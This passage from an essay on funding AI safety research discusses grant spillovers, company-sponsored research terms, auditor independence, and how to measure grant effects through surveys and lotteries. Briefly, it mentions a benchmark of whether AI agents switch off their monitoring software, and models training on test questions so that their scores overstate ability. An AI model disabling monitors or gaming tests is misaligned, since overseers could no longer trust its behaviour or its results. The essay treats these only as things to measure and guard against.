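
The estimate for close matches is much less certain, and the data are consistent with no spillover. So the evidence for large spillovers comes mostly from patents only loosely related to what the department asked for. The published study also finds that many of the benefits appear in different technologies. An energy department might not mind, since a better sensor is useful in many fields. In AI safety, how a result is used matters a great deal, because some spillovers would mainly make AI systems more capable.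 A safety funder should therefore ask who would use the result and for what, instead of counting every use as a benefit.

The earlier version also found a loss. With the medium match, other inventors in the winners' states produced about 2.4 more patents for each patent by a winner, but inventors in the rest of the country produced about 0.75 fewer. Competitors may have given up on a technology when they saw a rival get ahead. Comparing winners with near-winners would usually miss this loss, because most of the people who gave up had never applied. A grant to one well-known team could also discourage other AI safety researchers, particularly if the funder announces that the team will build the standard test for something.

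### What changes when companies pay

Spillovers also depend on who pays for the research. In *Cutting the Innovation Engine*, Babina, He and colleagues followed about 18,000 people who worked on research grants at 22 American universities between 2001 and 2017. About 1,300 of them depended on a narrow field in which federal funding suddenly fell by at least 40% and later recovered. The economists compared this group, before and after the cut, with researchers in fields that had no such cut. Because the funding recovered, the cuts probably had more to do with budget decisions in Washington than with a field running out of ideas.

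After a funding cut, researchers published about 15% fewer papers, and the missing papers were mostly basic research and work that others would have cited often. Their chance of founding a high-tech company fell by about 80% of its average level. But their chance of being named as an inventor on a patent roughly doubled, from about 0.23% a year. The additional patents received fewer citations than usual.

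Babina and colleagues think the main reason is that companies replaced some of the government's money. Total funding per researcher fell by 14%, much less than federal funding did, and private funding rose by 29% in fields that normally receive some. When a company owned one of the resulting patents, that company had paid for the research in more than 40% of cases, compared with the 1.6% expected by chance.

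The sponsors' contracts help explain this. One company's agreement with New York University's medical school gave the company ownership of all the results and made them confidential. Harvard's standard contract gives a sponsor the option to negotiate a license, exclusive if the sponsor prefers. Federal grants usually have no such terms, so a researcher can publish the results or start a company with them.

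The economists could track only biomedical papers, and the overall fall in publications is no longer statistically significant under stricter assumptions about how researchers in the same department or field resemble one another. The fall in basic and highly cited papers remains significant under those assumptions, though some of it may simply result from less funding.

In dollar terms, this is evidence of displacement. When federal money disappeared, companies paid for some of the work, so federal grants had presumably been replacing company money. But the two kinds of money produced different results. A safety funder might therefore want to replace an AI company's money in a university laboratory even if the professor would do the same amount of research either way, because the results would then be public. The funder should first read the company's agreement with the university, since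 the grant would improve little if the company already lets the professor publish everything.

A foundation can't assume that the research it funds will be as open as government-funded research. The private category in Babina and colleagues' data includes some nonprofits, and a nonprofit that demands control over results could cause the same problems as a company.

Over a longer period, losing funding can also lead researchers to change employers. The US military cut its support for university research by nearly two-thirds by the mid-1970s. Gross's *Retreating from Science* finds that young scientists with military funding in 1970 were more likely than their peers to leave universities, and many went into industry. Some patented more, but science-based innovation fell overall in the related technologies. AI safety researchers whose grants end may go to AI companies. They may do good safety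 research there, but the company will decide how much of it to share.

### Terms for open release

SBIR lets companies keep their inventions to encourage them to sell products. A safety funder wants other people to use the work, so the team should give everyone a permanent license to use and change whatever the grant paid for, though it can still own what it makes. A startup's other products can stay private. The budget should separate those products from the funded work, or the startup may put the useful parts of that work into its private software.

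The team should publish the code, the instructions and the raw results, including disappointing ones, by a fixed date. Thinking Machines makes a good case for this in its call for proposals, saying that negative results can show the limits of lasting safeguards. The funder should not be able to block publication, but it can allow a short, fixed delay, perhaps 60 days, for a developer to fix a security flaw.

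The license must also remain valid if the company is sold. Promptfoo's software was free before OpenAI bought the company, and people could keep using the version they had. But a new owner could keep future improvements private or stop maintaining the free version. A funder can reduce this risk by requiring the team to deposit a complete copy with a university or nonprofit.

Some material should stay private because it would help people cause harm. A test of whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon may contain expert questions and correct answers. Thinking Machines also wants researchers to build filters that remove hazardous material from training data. A team building one needs examples that experts have labeled as hazardous, and that collection would be useful to someone with bad intentions. The team could publish the method and overall results and share the examples only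 with laboratories it has checked. The funder should decide who may see the examples before the project starts, when nobody yet has a result to protect.

Tests also lose their value if models train on the questions. A developer may do this deliberately, or by accident when collecting the questions with other web data. The usual remedy is to publish part of the test and hide the rest. Suppose a team writes 1,000 tasks, publishes 200 and hides 800. If a model gets 95% on the public tasks and 70% on equally difficult hidden ones, it has probably learned the public tasks, and 70% is the better estimate of what it can do.

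Someone independent has to keep the hidden tasks, run them on new models and replace them as they leak, which costs money every year. A test that costs $1 million to build may be out of date in a year if the funder pays nothing to run it. If running it costs $200,000 a year, the funder might do better to spend $400,000 on a smaller test and keep $600,000 to run it for three years.

### When the company being tested pays

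AI companies are the obvious choice to pay for testing because they have the money and control access to the models, but a tester who depends on them has a reason to be lenient. Suppose an auditor earns $500,000 a year from a developer and expects to keep the contract for five years. If an unfavorable report would carry a 50% chance of losing the contract, publishing it would cost the auditor about $1.25 million on average. A fine or a damaged reputation would have to cost more than that to keep the auditor honest.

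The best solution is for someone other than the developer to choose the auditor. Developers could pay into a common fund, and a regulator could assign auditors and pay them from it. Until regulators require this, an auditor can protect itself through its contract. The contract should set a fixed fee for several years, prevent the developer from canceling because of a bad result, and let the auditor publish its findings without the developer's approval. An auditor can also limit the share of its income that comes from any one developer.

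A foundation could also pay a second team to repeat one in ten audits, chosen at random. Every auditor would know that someone might check its work, which would improve the audits that developers pay for. The repeat audits would also add research that no developer has any reason to buy.

The problem extends to research grants from AI companies. A researcher could use Thinking Machines' credits to study Inkling, the company's open-weight model, and then hesitate to publish an alarming result before applying for more credits. The credits are still useful, and a foundation could pay the researcher's salary and promise to replace the credits if the company withdrew them. That promise would probably cost very little because companies seldom want to be seen withdrawing credits.

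### Three projects

A company that makes software to check a bank's chatbot for leaks has customers, so the funder should not give it a grant. If small hospitals need the same protection and can't afford it, the funder can buy subscriptions for them. That gives the company more sales and leaves its investors to pay for development. Buying shares makes sense only if investors have turned the company down and the funder has good reason to think they are wrong.

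A shared public benchmark, such as the test of whether AI agents switch off their monitoring software, has many users and nobody to pay for it. The funder can order it under a purchase contract, but a small team will need part of the money in advance. On a $1 million contract, the funder might pay $300,000 at the start, $400,000 when the test runs on several developers' models, and $300,000 when another team gets the same scores. The contract should require the team to publish the code and give the hidden tasks to whoever will run them. A small prize for anyone who can cheat the test would help to find its weaknesses, and the funder should budget separately for running the test.

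A grant is the only suitable way to fund a theory project, because the project has no customer and the funder can't say in advance what a good result would look like. A purchase contract would push the team toward whatever it was sure it could deliver, and a prize wouldn't pay salaries while the team worked out what to prove. The terms can be simple, because mathematicians usually want to publish anyway. The funder's main concern is whether the grant changes what the mathematician works on. If the work produces a precise conjecture, the funder could offer a prize for a proof or pay for computing time so that AI systems can try to find one.

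## Testing a fund's effect from its first round

Howell's main estimates for the Energy Department begin in 1995 because she had no earlier rankings of the applicants. An AI safety funder could easily lack the rankings needed to study its own early rounds. Keeping these records takes little work, but the funder has to start before making its first award.

### What to write down, and when

Before each decision, reviewers should write down what they expect the applicant to do without the grant. For example, they might give the team a 60% chance of doing the project anyway, at about half the size, starting by June. They should do this for the finalists they reject too, because those are the only ones the funder can observe going without the grant. If reviewers expected 30% of the rejected projects to go ahead and 60% did, they probably also underestimated how many of the funded projects would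 have gone ahead without grants.

The funder should also keep the final ranking and every reviewer's scores for every applicant, because average scores hide how much the reviewers disagreed. Gush, Jaffe and colleagues (2015), in *The Effect of Public Funding on Research Output*, compared funded and unfunded applicants to New Zealand's Marsden Fund, a research-grant program. They followed the teams behind 1,263 proposals and used the fund's own evaluations to account for better proposals being more likely to win.

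Someone who hasn't scored the proposals should decide how many to fund, as a separate office did at the Energy Department. Reviewers who know that the money will run out after the 60th proposal can spoil a cutoff comparison by moving a favorite from 61st place to 59th, as may have happened in the Czech ALFA program. A foundation's finance director could set the number after the reviewers submit their ranking. The funder will sometimes have good reason to depart from the ranking, for example when two top proposals are nearly identical, and should record each case.

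Rejected applicants are harder to follow than winners because they have no obligation to the funder, but following only those who reapply can mislead. The Research on Research Institute (RoRI), which studies how funders make decisions, gives an example in *Largest study of its kind shows that the ‘Matthew effect’ in science*. Among researchers near the award line, those who lost and later reapplied had more highly cited work than those who had won the first time. Researchers whose work goes well after a rejection are more likely to reapply, so the comparison left out many of those who had done badly, and rejection itself probably hadn't helped the others.

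Searching the internet for rejected projects also misses a lot. Wang (2026), in *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket*, found later citation records for only 69.8% of the papers that a big machine-learning conference had rejected, even though those papers were already public. A funder should therefore have applicants agree, on the application form, to answer a short questionnaire after one year and again after two, and should pay them for each answer. Paying the Alignment Project's 41 unsuccessful finalists £200 per questionnaire would cost £16,400, or 0.06% of its £27 million.

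The funder should decide what it will measure before it sees any results. Stafford (2026), a researcher who helps funders run experiments, advises them to declare their main outcome and method of analysis in advance and promise to publish whatever they find. Without such a plan, a funder can look at five measures and report only the one that came out well. If the grants had no effect and the measures were independent, the chance of at least one "significant" result at the 5% level would be 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%.

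### Outcomes that suit alignment research

The SBIR studies could easily track patents and venture funding because public and commercial records cover both winning and losing applicants. These are poor measures for alignment research. A patent lets its owner stop others from using a method, while a safety funder usually wants every developer to use it. Most theory groups will never file a patent, so their count would be zero whether or not the grant helped. Venture funding goes to products that customers will pay for, so a safety fund that used it to measure success would often take credit for work that private investors would have funded anyway.

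Citations are better, but they show what other researchers find useful, and many may cite a safety method because it also makes models more capable. A funder could consider these instead:

| Measure | How to collect it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Whether rejected projects went ahead, at what size and how late | Ask the rejected finalists, then check their answers against what they publish | Applicants may shade their answers, and projects change |
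| Use of a tool by AI developers or government testers | Read their published test reports and ask their safety staff | Favors tools that developers would have built anyway, and some companies won't say what they use |
| Replication | Pay another team to repeat the main result | A result can be correct and unimportant, and safe work is the easiest to repeat |
| Blind rating by experts | Remove names and funding from both groups' results before experts score them | Experts in a small field recognize each other's work |
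| Researchers who entered the field | Record each team member's previous job, and where they work two years later | Some would have entered without the grant |

Most safety funders should mainly measure what happens to the projects they reject, because this bears directly on whether their grants added research and they can find out within about a year. If 12 of 41 rejected projects go ahead at full size, nine at half size and 20 not at all, the work that happened anyway equals 12 + 4.5 = 16.5 projects, or about 40% of what the applicants proposed. With 41 answers, the margin of error is roughly 15 points either way, which is rough but enough to distinguish a fund that mostly adds research from one that mostly pays for work already planned.

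The figure for the winners is probably higher than 40%, because other funders would have liked their projects better. The funder should also decide in advance how to count projects that start late. It might count only those that start within six months, since AI research goes out of date quickly.

Some rejected projects will go ahead because another foundation paid for them. A plain comparison of winners and losers counts a grant to such a project as adding nothing, although it would have freed the other foundation's money. The questionnaire estimates only *p* in the earlier formula for added research, so the funder still has to ask the other foundations about *r*, the share of freed money they would spend on comparable work. With *p* at 0.4 and *r* at 0.5, each dollar adds about 80 cents of research, while the plain comparison would give 60.

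Blind rating has a similar problem. Experts can't rate a project that never happened, and the rejected projects that do happen are probably the better ones. If the experts score only finished work, rejection will look less harmful than it is. The funder should give a project that never happened the lowest score.

### What one round can show

The fate of rejected projects is easy to learn from one round, but the effect of a grant on success is not. Suppose that a project counts as a success if another group uses its results within two years, and that half of the unfunded projects succeed. The Alignment Project's first round offers 60 winners and 41 unsuccessful finalists to compare. Their success rates will differ somewhat by chance alone. The typical size of that chance difference, the standard error, is

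√(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 60 + 0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 41) ≈ 0.10,

or about 10 percentage points. For the study to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the 5% significance level, the difference has to be about 2.8 standard errors (1.96 for the significance level plus 0.84 for the 80%). That comes to about 28 points, so the winners would have to succeed 78% of the time. By comparison, the Energy Department's first grants raised the chance of venture funding by about 9 points.

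Detecting a 15-point difference would take about

2 × 2.8² × 0.25 ÷ 0.15² ≈ 174

projects in each group. Few safety funders will have that many for years. They can get closer by pooling several rounds, or by pooling one round each from several funders:

| Rounds of the Alignment Project's size | Winners | Unsuccessful finalists | Smallest difference reliably detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 41 | 28 points |
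| 2 | 120 | 82 | 20 points |
| 4 | 240 | 164 | 14 points |
| 8 | 480 | 328 | 10 points |

Four funders, each running one round a year, could reach the third row in one year, while a single funder would need four. RoRI's *AFIRE* program runs experiments of this kind, at several funders at once where it can.

Funders can pool their results only if they use the same terms to mean the same things. The SBIR agencies had no common definition to separate specified topics from open ones. GAO found in 2025 that more than a third of the calls that three agencies labeled as specified topics in fiscal 2023 were as broad as calls that other agencies labeled open. Its auditors removed the identifying details from hundreds of topics and scored how narrow each one was. Safety funders that want to pool their results should agree on one questionnaire, and on what counts as going ahead, before any of them opens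 a call.

Pooling doesn't solve the other problem, that the 41 are not a random group. Expert reviewers and a moderation board turned them down. If the reviewers and board have any skill, the winners would have done better than the 41 even without the money. If, for example, 60% of the winners' projects would have succeeded unfunded, compared with 50% of the others, a study would find a 10-point gap even if the grants did nothing. After eight rounds that gap would probably be statistically significant, and the funder could mistake it for an effect of the grants.

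UK AISI staff also gave all the finalists weeks of help with their proposals. Comparing the finalists can't show whether that help did any good, and the help may have made the 41 more attractive to other funders.

Comparing applicants just above and just below the award line would reduce the bias, but one round has too few of them. Howell's study used 428 competitions. With ten applicants on each side, a study could reliably detect only differences of about 63 percentage points or more.

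### Drawing lots near the line

A lottery removes the bias. Reviewers rank the finalists as usual, then the funder funds the clearly strong proposals, rejects the clearly weak ones, and draws at random among those in between. Before the grants, the winners and losers of the draw differ only by chance, so any later difference beyond chance comes from the grant.

The Alignment Project could have funded its top 40 proposals, rejected the bottom 21 and chosen 20 of the middle 40 by lottery. It would still have made 60 awards, and the 20 losers would have been a fair comparison group for the 20 winners. But groups of 20 can reliably show only a difference of about 44 percentage points, and reaching 174 in each group would take nine such rounds. A lottery at one small fund will therefore show little unless other funders run the same one. Its results also apply only to proposals in the middle band,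 though these are the ones a bigger or smaller budget would affect.

Several large funders already use lotteries in selecting grants. *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) lists the European Research Council, the British Academy, the Volkswagen Foundation and the Health Research Council of New Zealand, among others. Most adopted lotteries to choose more fairly or to save reviewers' time, rather than to find out what their grants achieved.

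New Zealand's lottery has nonetheless provided a randomized test of research grants. The council began it in 2013, drawing winners at random from a shortlist chosen by reviewers. *The impact of winning funding on researcher productivity* (Barnett, Blakely and colleagues, 2024) followed 88 of the researchers for an average of 3.8 years. Winners published 5% fewer papers than losers and received 6% more citations. The likely range for the effect on papers ran from a 33% decrease to a 39% increase.

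A trial of that size would have missed any plausible effect. *The Impact of Research Grant Funding on Scientific Productivity*, a study of applicants to the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) between 1980 and 2000, found that a grant led to about one extra publication over five years, a gain of 7% for ordinary research grants and 20% for postdoctoral fellowships. Both figures fall well inside New Zealand's range. The NIH study attributes the small gains partly to competition in the market for research funding. A good scientist whom one funder rejects often finds another, so it is worth asking rejected applicants where their money came from.

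The British Academy runs a much bigger draw. Since 2022 it has awarded small research grants in the humanities and social sciences by lottery, worth £10,000 according to Times Higher Education's *Grants awarded by lottery popular with minority, junior scholars* (2025). The academy's fellows check each application for quality, and the roughly 60% that pass enter the draw. The latest round had more than 1,100 applications, according to the British Academy's *Partial randomisation trial extended after diversity of applicants and award holders increases* (2025), so about 660 people entered the draw. If a quarter of them won, researchers could detect a difference of about 13 percentage points between winners and losers from a single round.

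The academy doesn't have results on research yet. It has extended the trial to 2028 because the grants last up to two years, and three years was too short to see what came of them. Two outside academics, including Barnett, are analyzing the data.

In *Where next for partial randomisation of research funding?*, Stafford, Rombach and colleagues (2023) work through a more ambitious trial, which would test whether a lottery picks better projects than a panel does. They calculate that in a British health-research program, the trial would need 264 funded projects, or 1,320 applications at a 20% success rate. Allocating the grants would take 7.3 years, and the final patient data would arrive around year 17. AI safety funders can't wait that long, so they should use a lottery to learn what effect a grant has, and leave the comparison of lotteries with panels to other funders.

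### Objections to a lottery

A random draw can fund a weak proposal while a better one goes without. *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty* makes this criticism of the most common design, in which every proposal above a minimum standard has an equal chance. The remedy is to fund the strongest proposals outright and draw only among the others that reviewers can't rank.

But reviewers may be better at judging quality than advocates of lotteries suppose. Wang took 10,625 papers that the machine-learning conference had rejected and compared ways of choosing which to add if it had had more room. Choosing those with the highest average scores beat a random draw by about 7 to 11 percentile points in later citations, regardless of how many papers were added in the test. Choosing papers that one reviewer loved and the others didn't was no better than chance, so the result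 doesn't support letting one enthusiastic reviewer overrule the panel.

Wang's lottery drew from all the rejected papers, good and bad, while a funder would draw from a narrow band in the middle of its ranking. A finished paper is also easier to judge than a plan. In an Australian study that Wang cites, 59% of 620 funded grants would sometimes have been rejected with different reviewers. When a temporary budget increase let NIH's heart institute fund 165 projects below its usual cutoff, they produced about as much citation impact per dollar as the 458 above it. Drawing lots within the band probably lowers quality a little, and a safety funder can limit the loss by keeping the band narrow.

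Losing a draw might also hurt more than losing to better competitors, though the evidence so far points the other way. Golberg (2022), in *Arma 2022*, broadly welcomes the experiments but suspects that a real lottery will demoralize researchers more than a process that only feels like one. The British Academy's chief executive told Times Higher Education that rejected applicants accept a random result more readily, but the academy has reason to speak well of its own scheme. In New Zealand, applicants to the lottery scheme favored it by about two to one. Some people object that lotteries gamble with scientists' careers. The economist Pierre Azoulay, quoted in *A Partial History of Partial Randomisation* (Stafford, 2024), replied that the current system already does this, and does it haphazardly.

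Golberg also asks whether a university will treat two researchers equally at promotion time if both met the standard but only one won the draw. A funder can't control that, but for almost no money it can write to every applicant who reached the draw, saying that the reviewers judged the project worth funding.

The most serious practical objection for AI safety is the extra reading. The British Academy had about 600 applicants a round before the lottery and now has over 1,100, though simpler procedures may explain some of the increase. If a safety fund saw a similar rise and each first reading took two hours, it would need another 1,000 hours of scarce reviewers' time per round. The new applicants may be worth the extra reading, because they include people the funder would not otherwise have heard from. At the academy, researchers of Asian or Asian British heritage went from 13% of applications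 to 19%, and from 11% of awards to 17%, which suggests that the lottery had more effect on who applied than on who won.

A funder that isn't ready to award grants by lottery can run a shadow experiment, in which it makes its usual decisions and also simulates a lottery. Stafford and colleagues recommend this for questions such as whom a lottery would have chosen and how much panel time it would have saved. A shadow experiment can't measure what the grants achieve, because it doesn't change who gets funded. RoRI's *The experimental research funders handbook* includes a checklist for funders that want to go further.

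### How evaluations go wrong

A fund with 60 projects will nearly always have success stories. If every project has a one-in-ten chance of an impressive result with or without a grant, about six of the 60 will have one, and the chance of at least three is 95%. Success stories help explain what a fund does, but they are almost no evidence of its effect. Asking winners in a survey whether they needed the money is little better, since they hope to win again.

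Judging staff by how many of their grants succeed does more lasting damage, because it changes what they fund. For example, one grantmaker might have nine successes from ten grants, eight of which would have happened anyway. Another might have four successes from ten grants, one of which would have happened anyway. The first added one success and the second added three, yet the first would look far better in most performance reviews.

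Rewarding staff only for projects that would not otherwise have happened is no better, since a grantmaker could score well by backing ideas so bad that nobody else would fund them. A fairer review would look at results and also check the written guesses about what applicants would do without money against what the rejected applicants did. It would cover several years, because ten grants are too few to tell skill from luck.

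### What funders have published

SBIR has collected data on its winners for decades but still can't use that data to judge its results. Companies must tell the Small Business Administration what they have sold or licensed from past awards. In a September 2026 audit of awards from fiscal 2019 through 2024, GAO found that companies had filed the required data for less than half of their earlier awards. Some agencies hadn't told applicants about the rule, or hadn't checked that they followed it. Officials at the Small Business Administration said that even if more companies reported, they would not trust the data without verification, and suggested adding sources such as tax records of revenue. As a result, agencies can't tell from their own records whether open or specified topics lead to more sales.

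A safety funder can avoid this by holding back the last payment, perhaps 5% of the grant, until the team files its final report. The funder should ask for only a few facts that someone can check.

GAO's November 2026 audit looked at a different set of records, the checks that agencies run for foreign influence over applicants. Five agencies track these checks, using anything from spreadsheets to automated systems. In fiscal 2024 and 2025 they examined more than 28,000 proposals and identified over 1,700 possible foreign risks and more than 11,000 others, such as problems with patents or cybersecurity. All the SBIR and STTR agencies together made only about 6,400 awards in fiscal 2024, so a large share of the 28,000 proposals must have lost. The audit doesn't cover the results of the research, but agencies evidently can keep records on losing applicants when Congress requires them to, and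 those records would be a good start for studying what the awards achieve.

No AI safety funder seems to have published an estimate of how much difference its grants made, whether by comparing winners with rejected applicants or by another method. UK AISI's announcement of the Alignment Project's first 60 awards gives the number of applicants and describes three of the projects, but it would have been too early then to assess the awards' effect. Manifund's Trace database collects grants from public sources, so it can show who received money but not who applied and was rejected.

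In February 2027, a year after announcing the awards, UK AISI could ask each of the 41 unsuccessful finalists whether their project went ahead, how big it was, when it started and who paid for it. It could then check their answers against other funders' grants in Trace.
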